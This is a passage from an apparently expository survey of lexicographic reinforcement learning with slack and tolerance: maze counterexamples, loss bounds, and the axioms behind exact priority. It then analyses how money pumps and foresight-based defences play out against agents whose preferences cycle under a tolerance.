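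They tested the planner on simulated driving, using OpenStreetMap data for parts of ten American cities. Each state recorded the car's previous and current junctions, whether the driver was tired, and whether the car was driving itself. At each junction the planner chose a road and, where the speed limit was at least 30 miles per hour, whether to switch on self-driving. An attentive driver became tired with probability 0.1 at each step. The planner prioritised time when the driver was attentive and fatigue when the driver was tired, with a slack of 10 seconds on the expected time to the destination.

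On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the planner took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer, self-driving route when the driver was tired. Switching between the two orders of priority would produce that pattern even without slack. Wray and colleagues don't compare the result with a slack of zero, so the experiment does not show what effect the 10 seconds of slack had. The running times do suggest that the method is practical to run. Depending on the city, it took between about 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. For the New York map, with 3,608 states, it needed about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics card.

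The algorithms of Wray and Zilberstein for partly observable situations are likewise correct only within strong bounds on the slack.

### Slack on estimated values

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate Q from experience. In Q-learning, the standard method, it takes an action and moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The learner of Skalse and colleagues keeps one such estimate for each objective. When it updates Q₂, it uses the best Q₂ estimate among the next actions that are good enough on Q₁, since these are the only ones it would choose from.

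The learner chooses an action by filtering the available actions one objective at a time, as in the procedure that Manzini and Mariotti studied, using estimated action values as the scores and a tolerance τ. In the simplest version, it picks at random from the remaining actions, and it sometimes takes a completely random action to keep exploring.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the exact lexicographic optimum if the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in the same state. As printed, this condition excludes every case in which the later objectives matter. Those objectives affect a choice only when actions tie exactly on the first, and a tie makes the smallest gap zero, so no positive tolerance can be below it. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap, because their appendix discusses actions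 with equal values.

On that reading, τ only stops estimation errors from separating actions that are truly tied, and never lets the agent make a real sacrifice. τ is hard to choose because the designer can't generally know the smallest gap before the learner has found the values. Shrinking τ gradually towards zero would avoid having to guess that gap, but if τ shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the learner may discard one of two tied actions by mistake. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work, but they don't prove it.

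They also prove that, for a tolerance τ of any size, the learner's return on the first objective is in the long run at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. This reverses Wray and colleagues' calculation, since the designer fixes the tolerance per action and the bound gives the total.

A simple example reaches the bound. It has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 0 on the first objective at every step. With γ = 0.99, always taking the first action returns 10. The two action values differ by only 0.1, so with τ = 0.1 both actions pass the filter. If the second action does better on the second objective, the learner takes it every time, and its return on the first objective falls from 10 to 0 even though each step was within tolerance.

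The same bound holds for the second objective, compared with what an exact lexicographic agent would achieve on it. Relaxing the first objective only adds candidates, which cannot lower the best available value on the second. No such bound holds from the third objective down. Suppose actions A and B have values (5, 3, 9) and (4.5, 8, 0) and the tolerance τ is 1. An exact lexicographic agent picks A. The tolerant learner keeps both actions on the first objective and then picks B on the second, so its third value drops from 9 to 0. It would still pick B if the 9 were 9,000. A designer with three or more objectives therefore can't infer from a small τ that the agent will behave almost like an exact lexicographic one.

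The bound also does not guarantee that the learner settles on one policy. If an action lies exactly at the edge of the tolerance, small changes in the estimates could keep moving it in and out of the acceptable set. Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

Skalse and colleagues compared their learners with three algorithms for constrained problems in three simulated environments, with ten runs in each. One environment was a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent with probability 0.1 at each step. The neural-network version of the action filter was the safest learner on the grid, but it earned no reward. In another environment, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. Every algorithm had about the same collision cost as an agent acting at random, but all improved at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing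 gracefully. A designer who had put safety first might disagree, since the car did not learn to avoid collisions.

### A detour in a maze

Tercan and Prabhu use small mazes to show how a single threshold or slack can fail when it applies in every state. In the simplest maze, the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid a bad tile on the direct path. The agent receives a reward only at the goal. The designer wants the agent to walk around the tile, which takes two extra steps.

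Suppose the reward is 100 and γ is 0.99. An action that takes the agent straight into the goal is worth 100, and each further step multiplies the value by 0.99. The slack has to be large enough to allow the detour at the start but too small to let the agent waste time beside the goal.

| Position | Fastest action | Alternative | Gap | Slack required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cross the bad tile: 99 | walk around it: 97.03 | 1.97 | at least 1.97 |
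| Beside the goal | enter the goal: 100 | walk into the wall: 99 | 1 | below 1 |

No single slack value meets both requirements. With a slack of 2, the agent makes the detour, but when it reaches the square beside the goal, entering the goal and walking into the wall both count as good enough. Neither touches a bad tile, so the second objective ranks them equally. An agent that breaks this tie by choosing the wall will do so at every step and never reach the goal, though one that picks at random among tied actions would get there eventually. Tercan and Prabhu show that one slack can satisfy both requirements only if γ is below about 0.62, whereas designers normally set it close to 1.

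An absolute threshold does no better. If it is 100, only the final step into the goal meets it. Everywhere else the first objective alone determines the action, and the agent crosses the bad tile. If the threshold is 97, the detour meets it, but so does walking into the wall. Without discounting, every action after which the agent could still reach the goal is worth the full 100, so the agent can keep meeting the threshold without ever going to the goal.

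These difficulties depend on the second objective. If the second objective were finishing quickly, it would be enough to push the agent into the goal. Tercan and Prabhu suggest this is why Peter Vamplew and colleagues did not run into the problem in their 2011 experiments, where the second objective was to minimize time. Vamplew and colleagues had found a different failure, which occurs when the first objective gives rewards along the way and the learner doesn't account for those it has already received.

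Discounting also makes the effect of a detour depend on when it occurs. With the figures above, two extra steps reduce the discounted return by 1.97 near the goal but only about 1.82 eight steps earlier. A slack large enough for a late detour therefore allows the same detour at any earlier point. Thresholds have the opposite effect, since one low enough for an early detour also allows all the later ones. Tercan and Prabhu imagine a longer maze with a row of very bad tiles at the beginning, another at the end, and two rows of slightly less bad tiles between them. They assume that avoiding each row takes two extra steps. A designer might want the agent to avoid only the two worst rows, but neither a uniform slack nor a uniform threshold produces that policy.

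The evidence for these maze failures is algebraic. Tercan and Prabhu leave thresholded Q-learning out of the plots for their maze experiments, which test their own alternative. That method adjusts the policy directly instead of learning action values, and when it improves a lower-priority objective, it chooses a direction of change that should not reduce the higher-priority ones. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes. In another maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 did.

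They did compare the two methods on a task with six objectives, in which the agent walks down a branching tree to find a particular fruit. Thresholded Q-learning failed to find it. Their method's results, averaged over three runs, showed success with a suitable setting of one parameter. On this evidence, their method can work where thresholded Q-learning fails, but it isn't reliable.

### Slack on whole policies

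The agent beside the goal gets stuck because it judges each step separately. A designer can instead apply the slack once, to the return of the whole policy. Skalse and colleagues define near-optimal policies this way, keeping every policy whose return on the first objective is within ε of the best and then comparing those policies on the second objective. In the one-state example above, a slack of 0.1 on the whole return would let the agent take the second action once at the start, but not at every step. In the long maze, an agent allowed four extra steps would use them to avoid the two worst rows.

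Skalse and colleagues' second family of learners works with whole policies. The learner first improves its policy on the first objective until the return levels off. It then improves the policy on the second objective while keeping the first objective's return within a tolerance of that level. A penalty enforces this limit, and its weight grows while the policy falls short of it. But the tolerance is only a technical aid and shrinks towards zero as learning proceeds. A designer who wanted the agent to have lasting slack would have to keep the tolerance fixed.

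The general model for problems with fixed limits is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one return while keeping others within set bounds. Slack fits this model easily. The designer finds the best possible return on the first objective, J₁*, and then has the agent maximize the second return subject to

J₁ ≥ J₁* − δ.

The loss on the first objective can't exceed δ as long as the agent doesn't recompute its allowance along the way, and dividing δ into tiny amounts per action is unnecessary. Wray and colleagues acknowledge that constrained processes can express slack and may be more general than their model. They defend their model as a good compromise between what a designer can express and how much computation the model takes.

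In a constrained process, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose an agent has only two ways of behaving, with returns x = (2, 6) and z = (4, 2), and the slack is 1. The best first return is 4, and x falls 2 short of it, so an agent that can't randomize must choose z. If the agent tosses a fair coin between them, its expected returns are (3, 4), which is within the slack and doubles the second return. But half the time the agent chooses x and loses more of the first return than the slack allows, so whether a designer should welcome this depends on what the first objective measures.

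The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. If the agent reaches some state only once in a hundred runs, a large sacrifice there uses up little of its expected budget. If it starts in that state, the same sacrifice uses up a hundred times as much.

Some budgets also require the agent to remember what it has spent. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver who crosses a country on toll roads with a fixed allowance from an employer. The driver wants the most enjoyable destination and has no reason to save money within the allowance. The right road out of a city depends on how much of the allowance remains, so a policy based only on the current city can't be optimal in general. Tercan and Prabhu add the remaining money to the state, which makes a single reward enough. The driver receives the value of the destination if the trip stays within the allowance and a penalty proportional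 to the overspend if it doesn't. The paper proves that this reward ranks trips in the intended order. Adding the money to the state makes the set of states larger. With several thresholds, the agent also has to find out how many it can meet together.

### Exact priority from axioms

*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman (2025), avoids tolerance altogether. The authors start from conditions on preferences and work out what kind of reward these imply. The preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and must meet three conditions:

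- For any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- The ranking is transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. This condition is called independence.

Standard utility theory adds a fourth condition, continuity, which requires that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the agent still maximizes expected utility without continuity, but the utility may be a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically.

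Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one, which violates continuity. If continuity still holds among safe lotteries, they prove that exactly two numbers are needed. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe and then, if that is equal, the expected utility given safety. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer. From a different starting point, both sides are equally safe, and it goes for the higher reward.

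Shakerinava and colleagues also extend Hausner's result to sequences of events and prove that exact lexicographic agents share a useful property with ordinary ones. If the process is finite and the agent discounts every objective, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. An agent can find such a policy by choosing the action with the lexicographically best value in each state. The theorem doesn't directly cover the paper's own safety model, which doesn't discount the probability of staying safe. Constrained processes can lack such a policy, and Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which constrained processes violate along with continuity.

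The coin toss between x and z shows how a tolerance breaks independence. In a direct comparison with a tolerance of 1, the agent prefers z to x. Independence requires that preference to hold when each is mixed half and half with z. Mixing z with itself gives z, and mixing x with z gives (3, 4). But the agent prefers (3, 4) to z, because (3, 4) is within tolerance of z on the first objective and better on the second.

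So the convenient property comes with exact priority and doesn't automatically carry over to agents with slack. Exact priority is also rigid, which is why designers added slack. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where they can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

### Cycles among policies

The coin toss also recreates the preference cycle. Its expected returns of (3, 4) equal the scores of y. In pairwise comparisons with a tolerance of 1, the agent therefore prefers x to the coin toss, the coin toss to z, and z to x, although the designer supplied only two behaviors.

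The same thing happens whenever an agent can randomize between two policies that trade off the objectives. By varying the odds, the agent can get any return on the first objective between those of the two policies, so the returns can't fall into separate clusters. Any positive tolerance smaller than the difference between the two policies' returns on that objective then produces a cycle.

The learners in this section apply slack to the whole menu of actions or policies, so they can still choose, but which options the slack permits depends on what else is on the menu.

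Wray and colleagues don't discuss intransitivity. Skalse and colleagues' guarantees cover convergence and the size of the loss, and Tercan and Prabhu describe failures in which a learner can't reach certain policies. Shakerinava and colleagues assume transitivity as an axiom and derive lexicographic rewards only for preferences that satisfy it. No such reward, however many components it has, can represent the pairwise preferences of an agent whose tolerance produces a cycle.

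The loss bounds also assume a fixed decision process, in which the same actions are always available in each state and their consequences don't change. They place no limit on what an agent could lose to someone who chooses which options to offer it and in what order.

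## How a tolerance can be exploited one trade at a time

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the earliest money pump in print, in which a cynical head of department decides which jobs to offer a Mr. S. and in what order. The three jobs are a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate professorship to the assistant one, because in each case the prestige of the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the difference in rank.

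The head of department knows all this. Mr. S. pays $25 to be an associate professor instead of an assistant professor, then another $25 to be a full professor. The head then calls him back, points out that he would rather be an assistant professor, and says this can also be arranged. The dialogue ends there. Davidson and colleagues credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) dates the term "money pump" to 1965.

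A tolerance on salary reproduces these choices, as Tversky's comparison with his job applicants suggests. Suppose Mr. S. puts salary first and rank second, and counts each fee against his first year's pay. Moving from assistant to associate professor takes his pay from $6,000 to $5,475. Moving on to full professor takes it to $4,950, and moving back to assistant professor takes it to $5,925. The gaps are $525, $525 and $975. If his tolerance is at least $525 and below $975, he accepts all three trades and ends up in his original job with $75 less.

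The 1955 wording is looser than Tversky's rule. "Outweighs" suggests that Mr. S. weighs salary against rank instead of giving salary strict priority. A gradual rule that gives small salary differences disproportionately little weight would also fit him.

The fees also mainly illustrate a different complaint, that the agent has no best option. Davidson and colleagues count a choice as rational only if the agent prefers no other option to it, and none of the three jobs meets that condition. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free. The complaint about having no best option doesn't apply to agents with slack, because they can choose when all the options are offered together. The head of department can still exploit them, because he only ever offers one swap at a time.

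### Three trades and three fees

Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 1 holds z = (4, 2), and a trader charges 0.5 on the second objective for each swap. The offers include the fees the agent has already paid.

| Trade | The agent holds | The trader offers | Gap on the first objective | Why the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z for y | (4, 2) | (3, 3.5) | 1 | 3.5 beats 2 on the second objective |
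| y for x | (3, 3.5) | (2, 5) | 1 | 5 beats 3.5 on the second objective |
| x for z | (2, 5) | (4, 0.5) | 2 | 4 beats 2 on the first objective |

The agent ends with (4, 0.5). It would have refused to trade (4, 2) for (4, 0.5) directly, because the two options tie on the first objective and (4, 0.5) is lower on the second.

The trader can then start again. Past fees reduce what the agent holds and what the trader offers by the same amount, so they don't affect any comparison. In the next round the agent moves to (3, 2), then (2, 3.5), then (4, −1), losing another 1.5. If the second objective is money, this can go on until the agent has nothing left to pay with.

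Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* explains that a pump works only if the fees never reverse a preference. Here the fees for moving from z to y and from y to x must each stay below 2, which is what the agent gains on the second objective from each move. The fee for moving from x back to z has no limit, because the first objective decides that trade and the agent never looks at the second. If the trader charges 100 for it, the agent accepts and ends with (4, −99). The trader therefore doesn't need a second round and could even offer the first two swaps for free. An agent with exact priority would pay just as much to get from x to z, but it would never have given z up.

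The trader can also leave the agent worse off on the first objective, the one it cares about most. On the trade back to z, the trader can deduct any amount less than 1 from z's first score, and z will still lead by more than 1. If the trader deducts 0.9, the agent accepts a first score of 3.1 because it beats 2 by 1.1, and ends the round 0.9 below where it started. If the trader makes the same deduction from everything it offers afterwards, each further round lowers the agent's first score by another 0.9. Mr. S. likewise pays his fees out of salary, the objective he puts first on this reading.

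A gradual rule limits the fees but doesn't stop the pump. Under the rule that cubes differences on the first objective, x, y and z form the same cycle. The agent pays less than 1 to swap z for y, less than 1 to swap y for x, and less than 4 to swap x back for z, so a round costs it less than 6. The trader can still repeat the round. The tolerance makes the pump possible, and strict priority beyond it removes the limit on the last fee.

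### Losing ground without a return trade

A trader can also harm the agent without returning it to where it started. Suppose the agent holds (10, 0) and receives a series of offers, each 1 lower on the first objective and 2 higher on the second: (9, 2), (8, 4), (7, 6) and so on down to (0, 20). Each step is within tolerance, so the agent accepts all ten. The agent would have refused (0, 20), or even (8, 4), if the trader had offered it at the outset.

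The gains that accompany this cumulative loss can be tiny. If each step adds only 0.01 to the second score, the agent still accepts every step and ends with (0, 0.1).

An agent can accumulate losses without having a cycle of strict preferences. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone who sees no difference between neighbours in a long sequence, like Luce's coffee drinker, will exchange the first item for the last through a series of swaps between neighbours. An agent with a single objective and a tolerance of 1 could go from 4 to 3 to 2 in this way, although it strictly prefers 4 to 2. It can easily avoid this loss by keeping what it holds whenever the difference between two options is within its tolerance. A second objective removes this protection by giving the agent a positive reason to accept each swap.

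It is debatable whether (0, 20) is worse than (10, 0), since the agent has gained 20 on the second objective. The agent's own preferences don't settle the question, because it prefers each step but would refuse the whole change in a single trade. The designer has a clearer complaint, because a tolerance of 1 was supposed to permit a sacrifice of 1 on the first objective, and the agent has sacrificed 10.

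Some philosophers treat cases like this as evidence against transitivity. In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore describe the persistent argument behind these cases. An action has a significant benefit and a negligible drawback, so taking it once more always seems reasonable, but when it is taken very many times, the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

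White (2017) discusses a well-known case, Warren Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears a device that will give him constant pain for the rest of his life, and he receives $10,000 each time he raises its setting by one step. He never feels worse after a single step, so he always prefers to take the next one. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would rather be back at the start.

Tversky gives a more everyday example. A man intends to buy the simplest version of a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a good radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and so on. Each addition seems negligible next to the price of the car, and the buyer ends up paying $2,593 for a car with every accessory. He may then prefer the simple car, because he isn't willing to pay $504 for all the extras together. He has paid no fee for changing his mind, and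 he has received everything he paid for.

In the pump with x, y and z, the agent loses a total of 2 on the first objective as it moves from z to y to x, and the trade back to z restores it. If the trader stops before that last trade, the agent is left with (2, 5). A designer whose first objective is safety should find this worse than a completed round, which leaves the first score at 4 and lowers the second by 1.5, even though the completed pump is the more famous problem.

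### Exposure by kind of tolerance

How exposed an agent is to exploitation depends on what it measures its tolerance from. The table shows the results of the pump offers starting from z and the descending offers starting from (10, 0). The tolerance and the slack are both 1, the absolute threshold is 3, and the fixed bins are 2 wide with edges at the even numbers. An agent that sees all the options at once pays a single fee of 0.5 to leave z and nothing to leave (10, 0).

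| Rule | Result of the pump offers | Result of the descending offers | Would the agent have made the whole change in one swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic semiorder | (4, 0.5) | (0, 20) | no |
| Slack, one offer at a time | (4, 0.5) | (0, 20) | no |
| Slack, all options at once | (3, 3.5) | (9, 2) | yes |
| Absolute threshold | (3, 3.5) | (3, 14) | yes |
| Fixed bins | (4, 2) | (10, 0) | no change |

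A slack agent that compares what it holds with one offer at a time accepts the same trades as an agent using Tversky's rule, since the two rules give the same result for any pair of options. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if the agent can make a rational choice from the whole set of options in the cycle, and vicious if it can't. A benign cycle doesn't protect the agent from the pump, because the trader never lets it choose from the whole set.

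Longer menus protect a slack agent from cumulative loss only if the better options stay available. Suppose the agent sees all eleven options from (10, 0) to (0, 20) and takes (9, 2), after which (10, 0) disappears. The best first score is now 9, so the agent can accept an 8 and takes (8, 4). It drops another step each time its current option becomes the best one left. It would stop at 9 if it kept measuring its slack from 10, but then it would be using an absolute threshold of 9. The loss bounds for reinforcement learners with slack don't cover this case.

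An agent with an absolute threshold has one transitive ranking and accepts only trades that move it up that ranking, so no series of trades can return it to where it started or leave it lower. With a threshold of 3, for example, it trades z for y and then refuses to trade y for x.

The agent loses 7 on the first objective through the descending offers before it refuses (2, 16). It would have accepted (3, 14), or even (3, 0.01), in a direct trade for (10, 0). If the first objective is safety and someone has set the threshold too low, the result could be disastrous. But the trader hasn't moved the agent to any option that it ranks below (10, 0). The threshold is at fault, and it would do the same damage if the agent saw every option at once.

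Fixed bins also give the agent a single ranking. The agent at (10, 0) refuses (9, 2) because 9 falls in a lower bin. If it had started at (9, 2), it would have accepted (8, 4) and then stopped. Trades within a bin can never lower the first value by as much as the bin's width, and the agent accepts a move to another bin only if the new bin is higher.

### What the pump takes for granted

The pump with x, y and z works under five assumptions:

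- The agent judges each offer alone, as if it were the only choice it would ever make. This is myopic choice.
- What the agent has held or refused before makes no difference to its judgement.
- The agent will pay at least a small fee for an option it prefers.
- Each option stays the same option whatever has happened before.
- A trader knows the agent's rule and can supply the right option at each step.

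Inconsistent preferences aren't enough for a money pump without assumptions of this kind. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

Many automated agents are designed to choose based only on the current state, so they ignore their own history. *Money-Pump Arguments* states this assumption as Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. An online question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that agents would then have no memory. But an agent could remember every trade and still satisfy the principle if it never acted on the memory, and the trader would make the same profit.

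Reinforcement learners fit the assumption of myopic choice less obviously, because they take later steps into account. But they do so only within the process they have learned, which may not include a new series of offers. An agent that foresees the series or keeps to a plan raises separate questions.

Gustafsson supports the assumption about fees by arguing that anyone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so some fee is small enough to leave the preference unchanged. The fee must be something the agent cares about, but it need not be money. If that good comes only in whole units, the trader can ask for a small probability of losing one unit. Such refinements are unnecessary against Tversky's rule, because the agent will give up any amount of the second objective to get from x back to z.

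The assumption that options stay the same is easier to dispute for people. Davidson and colleagues treat an option whose value changes over time as a different option at each time, so someone who changes his mind doesn't have cyclic preferences. What an option is can also depend on the alternatives. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him only when he could have gone mountaineering, so "home" may mean different things in the two comparisons. Broome warns that if people could always redescribe options like this, no preferences would count as cyclic. For an agent that cares only about a pair of scores, there is little to redescribe, because (4, 2) is the same option whenever it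 turns up.

A trader who knows the rule sounds like the most demanding assumption. In a passage that Levy quotes, the philosopher David Lewis remarks of a similar argument about betting that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.)

But the pump can work even if nobody knows the agent's rule. Suppose x, y and z are offered one at a time, at random and equally often, and each swap loses the agent 0.5 on the second objective. Whichever option it holds, the agent will accept that loss to swap for exactly one of the others. On average it trades once in every three offers and completes a round, losing 1.5, about once in every nine. This only requires that the options keep coming back separately and that each switch carries some loss. A delivery vehicle could be pumped this way if it compares its current route with one alternative at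 a time and burns fuel whenever it changes course. A trader who knows the rule can pump the agent faster and charge more.

Random offers are much less likely to build up a large loss. Suppose switching is free and each offer is equally likely to be any of the eleven options from (10, 0) to (0, 20). The agent accepts any first score more than 1 higher than its own, so the further it descends, the more offers can take it back up. At (8, 4), one acceptable option leads down and one leads up. At (7, 6), one leads down and two lead up, and each further step down adds another that leads up. The chance of going from the top to the bottom without a jump back up is 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/9, or 1 in 362,880.

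The full descent becomes likely when the better options disappear as the agent trades. Tversky observed that someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y is usually committed to z, and that x is often no longer available. This prevents the money pump, which needs old options to come back, but it also means the agent cannot return to x to reverse a cumulative loss.

That doesn't require a trader either. Rabinowicz discusses a well-known case in which people save time by walking across a beautiful lawn. One extra crossing never makes a perceptible difference to the grass, so even if the lawn's appearance has priority over time, each extra crossing counts as an improvement. After enough crossings the lawn is visibly damaged, and the time saved doesn't make up for it. Rabinowicz notes that the case works without strict priority, as long as a single crossing never makes a visible difference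 and serious damage outweighs all the minutes saved.

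## Whether foresight or commitment protects the agent

The pump in the previous section works on an agent that judges each offer separately. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can defend itself by predicting its later choices and taking them into account, or by adopting a plan and keeping to it.

### One problem, four agents

Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 1 holds z = (4, 2). It can keep z, in which case it is offered no further trade, or trade it for y′ = (3, 3.5). If it trades, it can then keep y′ or trade it for x′ = (2, 5). Here y′ and x′ are y and x after fees of 0.5 per trade. In pairwise comparisons, the agent prefers y′ to z, x′ to y′, and z to x′.

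A myopic agent accepts both offers and ends with x′, which it ranks below the z it started with.

An agent with slack can plan by comparing all three final outcomes. The best first score is 4, so the agent rules out x′ and prefers y′ to z for its higher second score. It trades z for y′, intending to stop there. But if it plans again once it holds y′, z is no longer available, the best first score is 3, and x′ is within 1 of that, so the agent takes x′. It has lost 2 on the first objective under a tolerance of 1, although no plan it made would have lost more than 1. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because the agent picks a plan without considering whether it will later depart from that plan.

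A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them, a method called backward induction. It sees that if it held y′, it would take x′. Its first choice is therefore in effect between z and x′, and it keeps z.

A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it. If it uses slack to choose the plan, it trades z for y′ and refuses x′. A sophisticated agent uses foresight to avoid x′, but it also misses out on y′ because it can't rely on itself to stop at y′.

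The planner that Wray and colleagues designed would also end with x′ if it had a slack of 1 per action and no discounting. It would score the first trade at 3 on the first objective, on the assumption that it will then keep y′, but at 5 on the second objective, on the assumption that it will go on to x′. No available option gives (3, 5). The loss bound still holds, since it allows a total loss of 2 over two actions with a slack of 1 each. To limit the total loss to 1, the designer would have to cut the slack to 0.5 per action, and the planner would then keep z.

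The agent ranks x′ below z, but x′ has the higher second score, 5 against z's 2, so someone who weighed the two objectives might call the change from z to x′ an improvement. No one could say that of the full pump, which leaves the agent at (4, 0.5). If the trader also deducts 0.9 from the first score, the agent ends at (3.1, 0.5), which is worse than z on both objectives. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences relies on cases where the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, and ending with x′ is not such a case.

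Foresight limits the loss on the first objective whenever the agent can end the trading by refusing the first offer. The agent correctly predicts where accepting would lead, and it refuses if that outcome is more than 1 lower on the first objective than what it holds. For example, with ten descending offers from (10, 0) to (0, 20), the agent would accept the last offer at (1, 18), so it would refuse at (2, 16). At (3, 14) it would accept one more trade, knowing that it would stop at (2, 16), so it would refuse at (4, 12). The pattern alternates back to the first offer, which the agent refuses, keeping (10, 0). If the trader made only nine offers, the pattern would shift by one and the agent would take (9, 2) and stop. An agent that plans with slack and re-plans at each step accepts every offer in both cases.

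### A trader who repeats refused offers

Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that an agent who foresees a money pump can stop trading. Edward McClennen developed this reply using backward induction in 1990, and Rabinowicz made a similar argument in 1995.

The reply works against the standard pump, which adds a trade from x′ back to (4, 0.5). The agent would accept that trade at x′, so at y′ it would be choosing between y′ and (4, 0.5). These are within 1 of each other on the first objective, so it would keep y′. Knowing this, it can safely trade z for y′, which it prefers, and stop there. The extra offer helps the agent, which had to refuse both offers when there were only two.

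In 2000 Rabinowicz published a pump that defeats this defence. The trader makes three offers in all and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The final outcome depends only on how many times the agent trades: z for no trades, y′ for one, x′ for two and (4, 0.5) for three. A sophisticated agent works backwards:

- At the third offer it will accept, whatever it did before, because it prefers what the trader is offering and no more offers will follow.
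- At the second offer, if it has already traded once, accepting leads to (4, 0.5) and refusing leads to x′. If it hasn't traded, accepting leads to x′ and refusing leads to y′. It accepts in both cases.
- At the first offer, accepting leads to (4, 0.5) and refusing leads to x′. It accepts.

The agent makes all three trades, knowing where they lead, and ends with z minus 1.5. Rabinowicz proves that this happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never reverse a preference. Slack does not protect the agent here either, because at each step the agent compares only two predicted outcomes.

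The argument is weak because it requires the agent to predict what it would do after refusing the first offer, and by the same reasoning that refusal would be a mistake. An agent that has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. Gustafsson describes an agent that predicts lapses only after mistakes, and for that agent refusing the first offer is rational.

In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) presents a problem in which the reasoning doesn't depend on this disputed kind of self-trust. With the options of the running example, the agent holds z = (4, 2). The trader offers x = (2, 6) for z, then y = (3, 4) for x, then (4, 3) for y, and any refusal ends the series. The agent would refuse the last offer because y is within tolerance of (4, 3) on the first objective and beats it on the second, and it would refuse the middle offer because it prefers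 x to y. It therefore refuses the opening offer, since z beats x on the first objective by 4 to 2. The agent pays no one, but it stays at (4, 2) when accepting all three offers would have given it (4, 3) for free.

### Paying to be left alone

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) turns the missed gain into a payment. In its Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds z and the trader first offers to go away for a fee, say 0.5. If the agent refuses, the trader offers x for z, and if it refuses again, y for z. Accepting any offer ends the series.

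The agent would take y at the last offer. At the second offer, it would therefore choose x over y. So at the first offer, refusing leads to x = (2, 6) and paying leads to (4, 1.5). These differ by 2 on the first objective, so the agent pays. It could have kept z without paying by refusing all three offers.

This time the argument assumes only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself, at points it can reach without a mistake. Suppose the agent could refuse both the fee and x without a mistake. Before refusing x, it would rightly expect to end with y. But it prefers x to y, so refusing x would be a mistake. An agent that refuses the fee without a mistake must therefore take x. But it prefers paying the fee to ending with x, so refusing the fee is also a mistake.

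Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a longer series can extract over a million dollars from an agent, using options whose prices rise one cent at a time. An agent that follows Tversky's rule can lose a large amount without a long series, because it will give up any amount of the second objective, and almost 1 on the first, to avoid x.

With a longer cycle, the loss on the first objective can be far larger than the tolerance. Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 1 holds (10, 0), and the trader asks for a fee to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer (0, 20), then (1, 18), and so on up to (9, 2), each in exchange for (10, 0). Working backwards, the agent finds that if it refuses to pay, it will accept (0, 20). It will therefore pay any fee that leaves its first score above 1. The agent can lose almost 9 because the trader's later offers would still be open if it refused to pay.

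Gustafsson (2024) restates the case against the foresight response in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* because he thinks the point had not yet caught on, citing work by Sergio Tenenbaum (2020) and Johann Frick (2022) as evidence. Tom Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight response with dominance reasoning instead of backward induction, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find this not quite satisfactory.

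### The premises, tested on a tolerance agent

Gustafsson uses the Upfront Money Pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument has six premises:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- An agent that prefers A to B also prefers some slightly worse version of A to B.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at points that it can reach without a mistake.
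- What it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

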